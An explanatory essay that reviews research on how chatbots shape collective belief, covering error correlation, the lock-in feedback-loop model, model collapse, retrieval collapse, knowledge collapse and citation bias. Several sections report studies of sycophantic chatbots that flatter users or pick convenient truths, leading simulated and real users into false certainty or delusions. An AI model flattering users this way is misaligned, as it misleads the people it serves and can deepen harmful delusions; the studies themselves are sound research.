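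Experiments are better evidence, because researchers can decide who gets the advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to a chatbot made people somewhat more accurate and drew those who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The convergence was no smaller on questions of taste or morality than on questions with a right answer, and it was larger among people who used AI every week. Even a chatbot instructed to be more flattering did not push people apart, compared with no chatbot.

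People do take on what a chatbot tells them, and on average they benefit, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants who received AI advice were much less likely to admit that they didn't know, and that their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, or 11 when something was at stake. Accuracy can't fall like that unless people accept wrong answers. Someone who says "I don't know" is still looking, so losing those answers may matter to a field as much as losing accuracy.

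### Fewer mistakes, but shared ones

The two experiments' findings are compatible because a shared adviser can make each person wrong less often while making it more likely that everyone is wrong at once.

Suppose five doctors answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Working alone, each gets 200 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five are wrong together on about one question in 3,000 (0.2⁵), so on nearly every question at least one doctor has the right answer and can argue for it. Now suppose they all adopt the answers of a chatbot that gets 100 wrong. Each doctor makes half as many mistakes, but all five are wrong on the same 100 questions, and none of them has any reason to object.

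Real doctors read the same textbooks, so their unaided mistakes overlap too. When two sources are each wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that both are wrong as

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

Two doctors who are each wrong 20% of the time, with errors correlated at *r* = 0.2, are both wrong on 7.2% of questions. If chatbots halve each doctor's error rate to 10% but raise *r* to 0.77, both are wrong slightly more often, on 7.9%. If chatbots instead cut the error rate to 5% at the same *r*, both are wrong on only 3.9%. A good enough adviser can therefore reduce individual and joint errors for two people. This is harder in a large group, because each additional doctor who thinks independently makes a unanimous mistake less likely, whereas if all the doctors follow the same adviser, the probability of one stays at the adviser's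 error rate.

If just one of the five doctors keeps working alone, and that doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the number of questions all five get wrong falls from 100 to 20. The group's average error rate rises from 10% to 12%. That doctor's own patients receive all 100 of the extra wrong answers, while the other doctors' patients get most of the benefit of having someone who can spot the chatbot's mistakes.

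## Can a loop between users and models fix a false belief in place?

In the example of the five doctors, the chatbot influences the doctors but learns nothing from them. Real chatbots learn from their users, because developers train new versions partly on people's ratings and conversations. A mistake could therefore pass from people to a chatbot and back, and seem better supported each time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. The paper's mathematical model shows how this could happen if people and chatbots both mistake their own beliefs, repeated back to them, for new evidence. The paper's evidence that this is already happening is much weaker.

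### How the loop counts evidence twice

Suppose a person measures something once and gets 60. A chatbot learns from this person that the answer is 60 and later repeats it back. If the person mistakes the reply for a second, independent measurement, they become more confident in 60, although nobody has measured anything new. If the chatbot then learns from the person's increased confidence, its next answer will sound even more confident.

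Qiu and colleagues' model has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round:

1. Everyone, including the AI, takes a new measurement with some random error and adds it to a private average.
2. The AI combines its own average with what people believed in the previous round.
3. Each person combines their own average with what the AI believed in the previous round.

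The people never talk to one another. They and the AI share only their combined beliefs, not their private averages, so a person can't tell how much of the AI's answer is based on their own evidence.

When people and the AI combine beliefs, they give more weight to the more confident one. Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of the variance. It adds up across independent measurements, so ten measurements give ten times the confidence of one. The AI accepts a fraction λ₁ of the confidence each person reports, and each person accepts a fraction λ₂ of the AI's. These fractions represent trust, and a trust of 1 means accepting the reported confidence in full.

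### The threshold

If each person has confidence *c* and no new measurements come in, the AI adds up what it accepts from all of them and gets (*N* − 1)λ₁*c*. Each person then accepts a fraction λ₂ of that total, so one trip round the loop multiplies everyone's confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues reach the same result with a trust matrix **W**, a table of how much each party trusts each other party. If **p** lists everyone's private confidence and **q** their combined confidence, then

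**q**(*t* + 1) = **p**(*t* + 1) + **W** **q**(*t*)

The largest eigenvalue of **W**, here called η, is the factor by which the loop can keep multiplying confidence in each round. To find it, give the AI confidence *a* and each person confidence *b*, and require both to grow by the factor η:

η*a* = (*N* − 1)λ₁*b* and η*b* = λ₂*a*

Substituting one equation into the other gives η = √((*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂). The square root appears because a full trip takes two rounds, one from the people to the AI and one back.

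With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101, and the outcome depends on how far each side trusts the other:

- If both trust levels are 0.05, each trip returns 100 × 0.05 × 0.05, or a quarter, of the confidence that went in. The echoes die away.
- If both are 0.1, each trip returns exactly as much as went in.
- If both are 0.2, each trip returns four times as much. After five trips, the original confidence has grown 1,024-fold, while each person has taken only ten new measurements.

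Above the threshold, the confidence circulating in the loop grows exponentially, while private confidence grows by only one measurement a round. A person's latest measurement soon has almost no weight, and the combined belief stays close to where the early measurements put it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the combined beliefs have zero probability of approaching the true value. If it is 1 or less, they approach it with certainty, although at exactly 1 people become overconfident along the way. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the equations 15 times at each of three values of this product. At 0.9 the group found the truth, and at 1.1 it settled on a false value every time. The theorem as printed seems to contain a notation error. It refers to each person's private average, which always approaches the truth because it includes only that person's own measurements.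 The proof in the appendix concerns the combined belief, for which the result is correct.

### How wrong does the group end up?

In this theorem, a belief is false if it misses the truth by any amount, so the group may still get very close. If 100 people make unrelated errors, the average of their first measurements will typically miss by a tenth as much as one person's measurement. With a million people, the miss would be tiny. The group would be far too confident, but its answer would be nearly correct.

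The loop does serious damage when early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction and better evidence arrives later. For example, the success of acid-reducing drugs made the acid theory of stomach ulcers look right before there was good evidence that bacteria cause them. In a group above the threshold, that later evidence would barely have changed anyone's beliefs. In the model, measurements are equally good throughout, so it leaves out this case, which critics have most reason to fear.

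### Does trust stay high in a large group?

A threshold of 0.1 seems easy to cross, and for a billion users the formula lowers it to about 0.00003 each way. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust usually falls as a group grows. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

Whether lock-in happens depends on how fast the AI's trust in each user falls as the group grows. Suppose the AI treats all its users together as a single source, so that λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1). The size of the group then cancels out of the formula, leaving only λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI's evidence more than their own. An AI built this way would be safer but would waste information, since a million independent observers know more than one.

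An AI that defers to experts gives little weight to what ordinary users believe, so the loop through them is weak. But experts use chatbots too. If all 100 specialists in a small field consult one chatbot that learns from their beliefs, the field matches the case of *N* = 101. Deference to experts may therefore move the loop to the people best placed to find the error.

People also differ in how much they trust AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of how people revised their beliefs over repeated exchanges with AI, found that many reported beliefs did not change at all, while a smaller number changed a lot. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to cover such differences. The condition becomes that the AI's trust in each person, multiplied by that person's trust in the AI and added up over everyone, stays above 1. A few heavy users could therefore keep a loop going. But anyone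 who ignored the AI would keep averaging their own measurements, reach the truth, and be able to point out the mistake.

### Would nobody notice the echo?

People in this model never become suspicious of the AI. After 1,000 measurements, a person's own data may average 50, yet they still believe 60 because the AI is so confident of it. A real researcher would start to doubt the AI. The extended theorem allows trust to change, but only slowly, and it no longer implies lock-in if people lose enough trust to bring the sum below 1.

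The general theorem also predicts lock-in too often. It doesn't distinguish people from AIs, so it applies equally to a community with no AI. If 101 people all talk to one another and trust each other equally, the largest eigenvalue is 100 times their level of trust, and any trust above 0.01 is enough for lock-in. By that standard, hardly any close-knit profession could correct a shared mistake. Yet less than twelve years after Marshall first presented evidence that bacteria cause ulcers, an expert panel accepted it. Real communities must discount some repeated claims, or respond to striking new evidence in ways the equations leave out. Critics can reply that specialists often know who heard what from whom, which a chatbot's answer usually doesn't show.

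In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who started out undecided about a claim and discussed it with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In some replies, the chatbot picked whatever would best support the opinion the user had just expressed. When it did this in every reply and the user thought it was impartial, the user became at least 99% certain of the false answer in half the conversations.

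The simulated users, who reason better than any human does, were much less likely to become certain of something false when they knew the chatbot might flatter them and could work out how often. They still reached false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that they learned to ignore it. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helped, but a chatbot that selected only convenient truths harmed informed users more than one that made things up, probably because they found the bias harder to detect.

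A chatbot could also discount repeated claims. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to tell new observations from repeated ones when each report came with a record of its origin. After a claim had been repeated eight times, the models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than with ordinary training. They still responded to new evidence, so they hadn't simply stopped updating. The gains carried over to a simulated loop with users. But the researchers supplied the records of origin, and users seldom mention that an opinion they type in came from a chatbot.

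### Evidence from outside the loop

Models also learn from things other than people's opinions. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model when a proof or a program passes an automatic check. This training will correct a model's belief that a faulty program works, however many users share that belief. Qiu and colleagues accept that such training and human fact-checking both counteract lock-in, but they leave open whether lock-in is the stronger effect.

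Their equations suggest that a small amount of outside evidence would not be enough. The AI in the model already takes its own measurement every round, but above the threshold that measurement is overwhelmed, as are everyone else's. Checkable results help more if they also reduce how much the AI learns from users' beliefs, because that lowers λ₁. Reducing that learning is easiest where a check takes seconds. A trial on diet or the long-term effects of a drug may take years, and until then developers have little to rely on except what people think.

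Outside evidence can shift even firmly held beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, people had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about one they believed. The chatbot's replies drew on facts that these people had not supplied, so it did more than repeat their own views. But this is reassuring only about falsehoods that experts already reject, because a persuasive chatbot would spread a mistake that the experts shared.

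### A simulation with 100 artificial people

Qiu and colleagues also tried the loop in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The same model played an authority that these agents believed was an expert, though it formed its opinions by reading theirs. In each round the agents consulted the authority and restated their views. The four topics were whether public debate had become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier.

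A larger model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at each end. On all four topics, the agents' opinions lost most of their variety and gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The instructions may explain some of this, because they barred the agents from answering "it's a complex issue" and required an unambiguous stance, which rules out the middle of the scale. None of the four questions has a known correct answer, so the simulation can show that opinions converge but not that they converge on something false. The agents also never received new evidence that might have changed their minds, and Qiu and colleagues list adding such evidence among the improvements they would like to see.

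An earlier version of the simulation shows that a design choice can produce lock-in. In it, 100 artificial users questioned a tutor and updated a shared list of 100 statements, which the tutor also read. In two of three runs, the whole list came to cover a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The software deleted any statement ranked below 100th, and when Qiu and colleagues removed that limit, the lock-in disappeared. They dropped this version and reported the failure in an appendix.

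AIs may also converge more readily than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants repeatedly revised stories. All-AI groups lost diversity, while groups of both people and AIs better balanced diversity and creativity.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

The real-world data should be the strongest part of the case. WildChat is a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had through a free site with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if new model versions learn from users and then reinforce what they learned, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied after each release.

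To measure variety, the researchers had a language model extract more than five million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. Two concepts count as similar if a small branch contains both, and as unrelated if they meet only at the trunk. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They then checked whether the trend in variety suddenly bent downwards on the dates when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend is some evidence that the switch caused it.

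On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. Other results were mixed:

- Over the whole period, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations.
- For the last GPT-3.5 update, several alternative measures of variety showed no clear change, and one pointed upwards.
- When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the six were statistically significant. The main measure, which covered 181 users, fell just short (*p* = 0.07).

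Even a clear drop would have been hard to interpret. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities, its style and what it learned from users, and any of these could change what people ask about. Users who mention fewer moral and political ideas haven't necessarily changed their beliefs, let alone adopted false ones. Qiu and colleagues call the results early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

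The people using WildChat may have changed too. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. Users as a group changed noticeably over six months, but mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Individuals changed only about a third as much. The same could have happened on WildChat, so the analysis of individual users matters most, but its results are the weakest. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and much automated traffic, and that it identifies individuals unreliably, by a scrambled internet address. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, but did not resolve the high share of experts or the unreliable identification.

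The data also come from models of 2023 and early 2024, which had far fewer users than today's. The analysis therefore can't show whether the loop has since grown stronger or weaker, and no published study appears to have repeated it on newer models.

### What happens when real people take part

Qiu and colleagues called for randomized trials with human subjects. Researchers have since tested parts of the loop, though apparently nobody has run a trial in which a model retrains on the beliefs of people it has influenced.

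Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether people treat an echo of their own belief as evidence for it. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "each number rises by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both rules, but might learn a lot from 2, 8, 14, which fits only the real one. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5 points out of 100. When the examples were even numbers chosen at random, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. People who got less informative examples were therefore more confident and more often wrong. The task is an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and people's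 natural guesses tend to miss its rule.

People don't always gain confidence when an AI agrees with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with 377 Americans, participants who already leaned strongly towards an answer barely changed their estimates on average when the AI recommended the same answer. They double counted less than the lock-in model assumes, although someone who is already 95% sure has little room to become surer.

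The most direct evidence that users and chatbots influence each other comes from people who suffered harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the person. People influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on people lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going. The logs can't prove cause and effect, and 19 people from such an unusual group don't represent ordinary users.

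These loops also ran inside single conversations and led people to private delusions, often that they had made the chatbot sentient. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users likewise split between the true and the false answer, depending partly on which way they first happened to lean. Flattery of this kind makes people's beliefs diverge. For a whole population to lock in the same false belief, a model would have to give everyone the same mistaken answer and then learn from their agreement.

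### A rival model

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a less drastic conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of their contacts and an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Averaging creates no extra confidence, so confidence doesn't grow out of control. The group always reaches agreement, and the economists ask how far the agreed answer is from the one people would reach by pooling all the original evidence fairly.

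The AI can move the group closer to that answer or further from it, depending on whose beliefs it learns from. Suppose people form two communities, one twice as large as the other, and talk mostly with members of their own. The larger community already has too much influence. If its beliefs receive more than 80% of the weight in training, the AI always makes the outcome worse, and the harm grows as the communities become more separate. Giving extra weight to the smaller community helps only when the separation is moderate.

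How fast the AI updates also matters. A developer can't know exactly how separate the communities are or how much each relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would help across a wide range of cases. A range of such weights exists if the AI updates slowly, but essentially none exist if it updates quickly, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped. Rapid updating also lets a correction reach every user within days, so its benefit depends on whether the update brings in new evidence or only users' latest opinions.

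Several smaller AIs, each trained on the community that knows most about its topic, always did better in this model than no AI at all. Replacing them with one AI for everything made people's beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. But because no evidence arrives after the start, the model can't show whether a settled belief would resist new facts. In Qiu and colleagues' model, which does address this, a settled belief can resist new facts, but that result depends on assuming that people and the AI go on trusting each other whatever the new facts are.

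## What happens when model-written text becomes the source for later answers?

In Qiu and colleagues' loop, the AI learns directly from what its users believe. Real chatbots learn far more from published text, and models now write a good deal of it. An AI's answer can influence later ones in three ways. A developer may train a new model on text that contains the answer, a chatbot may retrieve a web page based on it, or people who already have the answer may stop investigating, so no better evidence appears. Training on model-written text mainly makes models worse in general, and developers can largely prevent that by keeping human text in the training data. The other two could do more to protect a mistaken consensus, but most of the evidence for them comes from simulations and mathematical models.

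### How much of the web do models write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran two programs that detect AI writing and corrected the results for each program's estimated error rate. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

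Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those dated after ChatGPT's release. They used one of the same detectors but did not correct for the detector's errors. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, counts only newly published articles. It estimates that about 50% are mostly AI-generated and that this share has been level since early 2025.

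Model-written text is least common on the sites that experts run. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the web's best-connected sites and 27.5% for its least connected. A chatbot that defers to universities and health agencies therefore draws on some of the least affected parts of the web. Relying on these sites protects the chatbot only if the people who write the pages reach their own conclusions, and software that detects model-written text can't check whether they do.

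### Why rare claims disappear first

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data. In this process, called model collapse, rare content disappears first.

A minority claim can disappear from model-written text by chance alone. Suppose one text in a collection of 1,000 about a disease contains such a claim. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new texts contains the claim is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if none does, no later model in the chain can recover it. The chance that the claim has disappeared after ten generations is about 84% if it starts in one text, about 18% if it starts in ten, and well under 0.1% if it starts in 50.

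Models trained on model-written text tend to lose rare material, whether or not it is true. This effect, called model collapse, is therefore mostly a general loss of quality, but it can still hurt dissenters who are right, since new discoveries start out rare.

### Keeping human text in the mix

Mixing in human text slows the loss considerably. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The models generated each word based mainly on the two before it. Le trained each new model on the previous one's output, mixed with varying amounts of Darwin's text, and counted how many of the book's rarer words remained in the training text after 12 generations.

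| Human text in each generation | Rare words left, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |
| All earlier text kept, including the original | 100% |

The result in the last row matches earlier work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that models avoid collapse when developers add model-written text to the human text instead of replacing it. Developers can avoid the complete collapse seen in the first experiments by keeping the archives they already have. But those archives don't cover later discoveries, which someone still has to write about.

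The way developers filter model-written text may matter more for dissent. Le also ran the experiment on the language model OPT-125m without adding any human text. When Le kept a random half of each generation's output, 57% of the rare words survived ten generations, compared with 5% when Le kept the half that the model rated most probable. A filter that favours typical text could remove unusual claims in the same way, whereas one that checks claims against the facts would bring in outside information. However, Le counted words rather than claims, and OPT-125m is very small by current standards.

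### When a chatbot retrieves its own answers

Retrieval can work much faster than training, because a new page can affect answers as soon as a search finds it. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with retrieved documents.) They took 1,019 questions, along with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering them. Each round had three steps:

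1. The model answered the question ten times, using the sources it had been given.
2. It expanded one of these answers into an online article, with instructions not to change the substance.
3. The article became a possible source for the next round.

In the most realistic version, each model-written article joined a pool of pages from which a search tool chose passages. In the other versions, the articles replaced the original sources, either one per round or all at once.

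Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items or, for questions that don't call for a list, when all the answers they compared said essentially the same thing. By this standard, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the version with a search tool, the share was between 2% and 32% at the start and between 74% and 83% at the end, depending on the set of questions. No collapse occurred without the added articles.

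When Druck and Smith replaced one source per round with a model-written article, the share of list questions that had collapsed rose from 3% to 23% after the first replacement. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. The models' articles were often clearer and more direct than the original pages, but the models still favoured their own articles when the comparison was limited to sources with top scores for directness, organization and relevance.

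Which answers survived depended partly on luck. One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live-video site. At first, half the answers included xQc and many included Ninja. After five rounds, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja. Each of nine separate runs of this question ended with a different set of names. Across the experiment, names that appeared in only a few of the first answers usually dropped out, while names that appeared in all of them dropped out only 7% to 10% of the time.

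The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of collapse, because every round added an article on the exact question asked and nobody published anything else. Druck and Smith of Graphite also left out factual questions, because answers to those should already be uniform. Their results therefore don't show that retrieval would entrench a medical error. If nearly every source already repeats the error, there is little variety left to lose. The danger is greater on questions experts haven't settled, where retrieval could make one of several reasonable answers the only one before anyone has the evidence to choose between them.

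Chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Druck and Smith put the figure for ChatGPT at 43% in June 2026, using their own questions, most of which compared products, places or people. Such pages may be accurate, and nobody knows how many repeat a chatbot's earlier answer.

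Removing AI-written pages from search results would only partly solve the problem. Druck and Smith point out that a writer might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write the article unaided. A detector would correctly classify the prose as human-written, although the list came from the model. A doctor who asks a chatbot what is known about a disease and then writes a review could pass on a mistake in the same way. Writers also copied one another when they all relied on Google's top results, but chatbots make such articles much cheaper to produce.

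### Has a real mistake gone all the way round?

Nobody appears to have documented a complete case in which a chatbot makes a mistake, an author repeats it in a published source, and later chatbots cite or learn from that source. The closest example is in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, which describes a researcher who invented a skin condition called bixonimania that several popular chatbots treated as real. This shows that a false claim can get into chatbots' answers, but the claim started with a person, and the article does not follow it from those answers into new publications.

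It is hard to trace a claim from a chatbot's answer into published text, because conversations with chatbots are private and authors seldom say which of their claims came from a chatbot. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that such claims rarely become sources for later answers.

### When people stop finding things out

Andrew Peterson's 2024 paper *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* is about the people who use AI rather than the AI systems themselves. In Peterson's model, people can learn from AI, which mostly returns common views, or by traditional methods, which cost more but reach the full range of knowledge. If enough people choose AI, public knowledge narrows toward the common views, even if the rest is still in libraries. People who expect unusual knowledge to be valuable may still use the traditional methods, so the narrowing isn't inevitable.

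AI could also lead people to produce less new knowledge, even if its advice is accurate. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Someone who works on a case learns about it and, as a by-product, adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. Accurate AI advice about the case removes much of the reason to do this work. Each person gains at first, but later generations inherit less general knowledge, and the advice is useless without it.

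The model measures general knowledge by its precision, *X*. Effort adds to it, and changes in the world make some of it out of date:

1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *kE*) + *s*

Here *E* is everyone's total effort, *k* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and *s* is how much the world changes in each period.

Knowledge collapses from any starting point if the AI is accurate enough and effort is elastic enough. Elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%, and its critical value is 4. A 10% fall in that reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1 and by about 41% if it is 5.

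The threshold is 4 because of how effort changes when general knowledge, *X*, is almost gone. The effort needed to maintain it is then proportional to *X*², so halving *X* cuts the required effort to a quarter. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*. If the elasticity is 2, halving *X* therefore halves the effort people make, which is more than the quarter required, so knowledge can recover. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is less than required, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

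When the elasticity is below 4, a more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but can't eliminate it. When it is above 4 and the AI is only moderately accurate, the outcome depends on how much general knowledge people start with.

General knowledge in this model becomes vague without becoming wrong in any particular direction, so the model doesn't describe an entrenched error. But relying on AI could still make errors harder to correct, because corrections often begin as by-products of ordinary work. Robin Warren noticed the bacteria that cause ulcers while examining stomach samples. A pathologist who relied on a program to read the samples might not have looked closely enough to notice them.

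### How sharply would people cut their effort?

Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure the elasticity on which their result depends. Kallel and El Louadi make this one of their main objections in their July 2026 critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They expect the elasticity to vary widely between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine answers well. People whose effort nobody monitors may cut it much more.

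Kallel and El Louadi also object that the basic model gives AI no role in producing general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has already added to what biologists know. AI can also increase what the public gains from human effort, such as by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. If these contributions are large enough, general knowledge could grow as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues did test a version in which AI generates some knowledge but isn't a perfect substitute for human effort. General knowledge could still shrink a lot in that version, but not to zero.

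Two of the other objections are weaker. One is that people have raised similar alarms before, as when Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. But Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI can replace a step of reasoning, which writing could not. Another is that governments could hardly carry out the economists' suggestion of forcing companies to make AI less accurate. That is a problem with the remedy, and the mechanism could still be real. The remaining objection is that the model's fixed division of knowledge does not account for new skills that people may develop by working with AI.

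The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be thinking just as hard and having the same discussions in private chats, but other programmers can't read or correct the answers there.

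Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring elasticity as companies introduce AI to different teams at different times. But they define it as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues define it as the response of effort to its reward. Kallel and El Louadi's measurement therefore wouldn't directly show whether elasticity as Acemoglu and colleagues define it is above 4.

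### Who pays for knowledge that others copy?

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a paradox about learning by copying. Copying takes less effort than finding something out, so it spreads. But the world changes, and as fewer people investigate, more of what people copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when it is no more beneficial than investigating, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

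Le applies this to chatbots. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it takes effort worth 0.3, so people who investigate always end up with 0.7. Asking a model takes no effort, so people who ask end up with an average equal to the model's accuracy. As long as the model is right more than 70% of the time, people switch to asking it. Fewer of them then write anything new for the next model to learn from, so accuracy falls to 70% and people average 0.7 again, whether they ask or investigate.

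This result depends on everyone having the same cost of investigating. When Le varied the cost between people but kept the same average, the average payoff rose to 0.84, and those with the highest costs gained the most. Checking answers also raises the average payoff, to 0.93 if a check costs 0.05 and people who find a mistake then investigate. However, *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another economic model, treats people's ability to check AI output as a public good that reliance on AI wears down. Le hasn't tested the equilibrium on real users, and the model leaves out the grants and prizes that pay researchers to investigate regardless of what the public does.

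Le used OPT-125m to test whether copied knowledge goes out of date. The models learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, and some of them moved between model generations. In one set of runs, each new model started from its predecessor and trained on 30% current text and 70% text written by that predecessor. When 5% of the people moved each time, the models gave a former address for 5% of people. When 40% moved, they gave one for 21%, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on current text.

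When expert opinion changes, most existing text still gives the old answer. Le's simulations of users and models suggest that answering with the consensus view would make this problem worse. With 5% of facts changing each generation, a model that gave each answer as often as it appeared in the training text needed about 12% of that text to come from people who had checked the facts themselves. A model that always gave the majority answer needed 32%, because it kept repeating the old answer until the new one was in the majority. The simulations gave old and new statements equal weight, so a chatbot that favoured recent sources could switch sooner.

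## Does reliance on AI make life harder for scientific dissenters?

A new finding can replace an old answer only if someone looks for it, publishes it and persuades others. AI can now affect each step, because scientists use it to search the literature, analyse data, and write and review papers, and the public uses it to find out what scientists think. In experiments, models favour papers that are already famous, and AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. But after researchers started writing with AI, they cited slightly newer and less famous work. None of these studies compares a paper that challenges the accepted view with an equally good one that supports it, so they can't show that AI penalizes dissent itself.

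### Searching the literature

Well-known papers attract more citations partly because they are well known, a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. A dissenter's first paper starts with no citations, so a search tool that favours much-cited work will tend to hide it. Such a tool will also tend to hide obscure earlier findings that a dissenter needs, like the reports of stomach bacteria that Marshall found in library archives.

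Models strongly favour much-cited work when they answer from memory. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the details of 10,000 papers, including abstracts, and asked it to suggest references for each. Fewer than half of its suggestions matched real papers. Of those that did, about 90% were in the most-cited 10% for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' actual reference lists. The suggestions were about as close in topic to each paper as its real references were, so a researcher who used them would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

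Models also write about earlier work less critically than people do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to replace them, given the paper's title and the sentences on either side. In the originals, 19% of citations were used to disagree with earlier work or present it as a rival, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' versions. The models replaced critical sentences with supportive ones 12.5% to 31% of the time, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones less than 8% of the time. They had to guess what each author thought, but the originals had about as many supportive sentences as critical ones, so unbiased guesses would have produced about as many errors in each direction.

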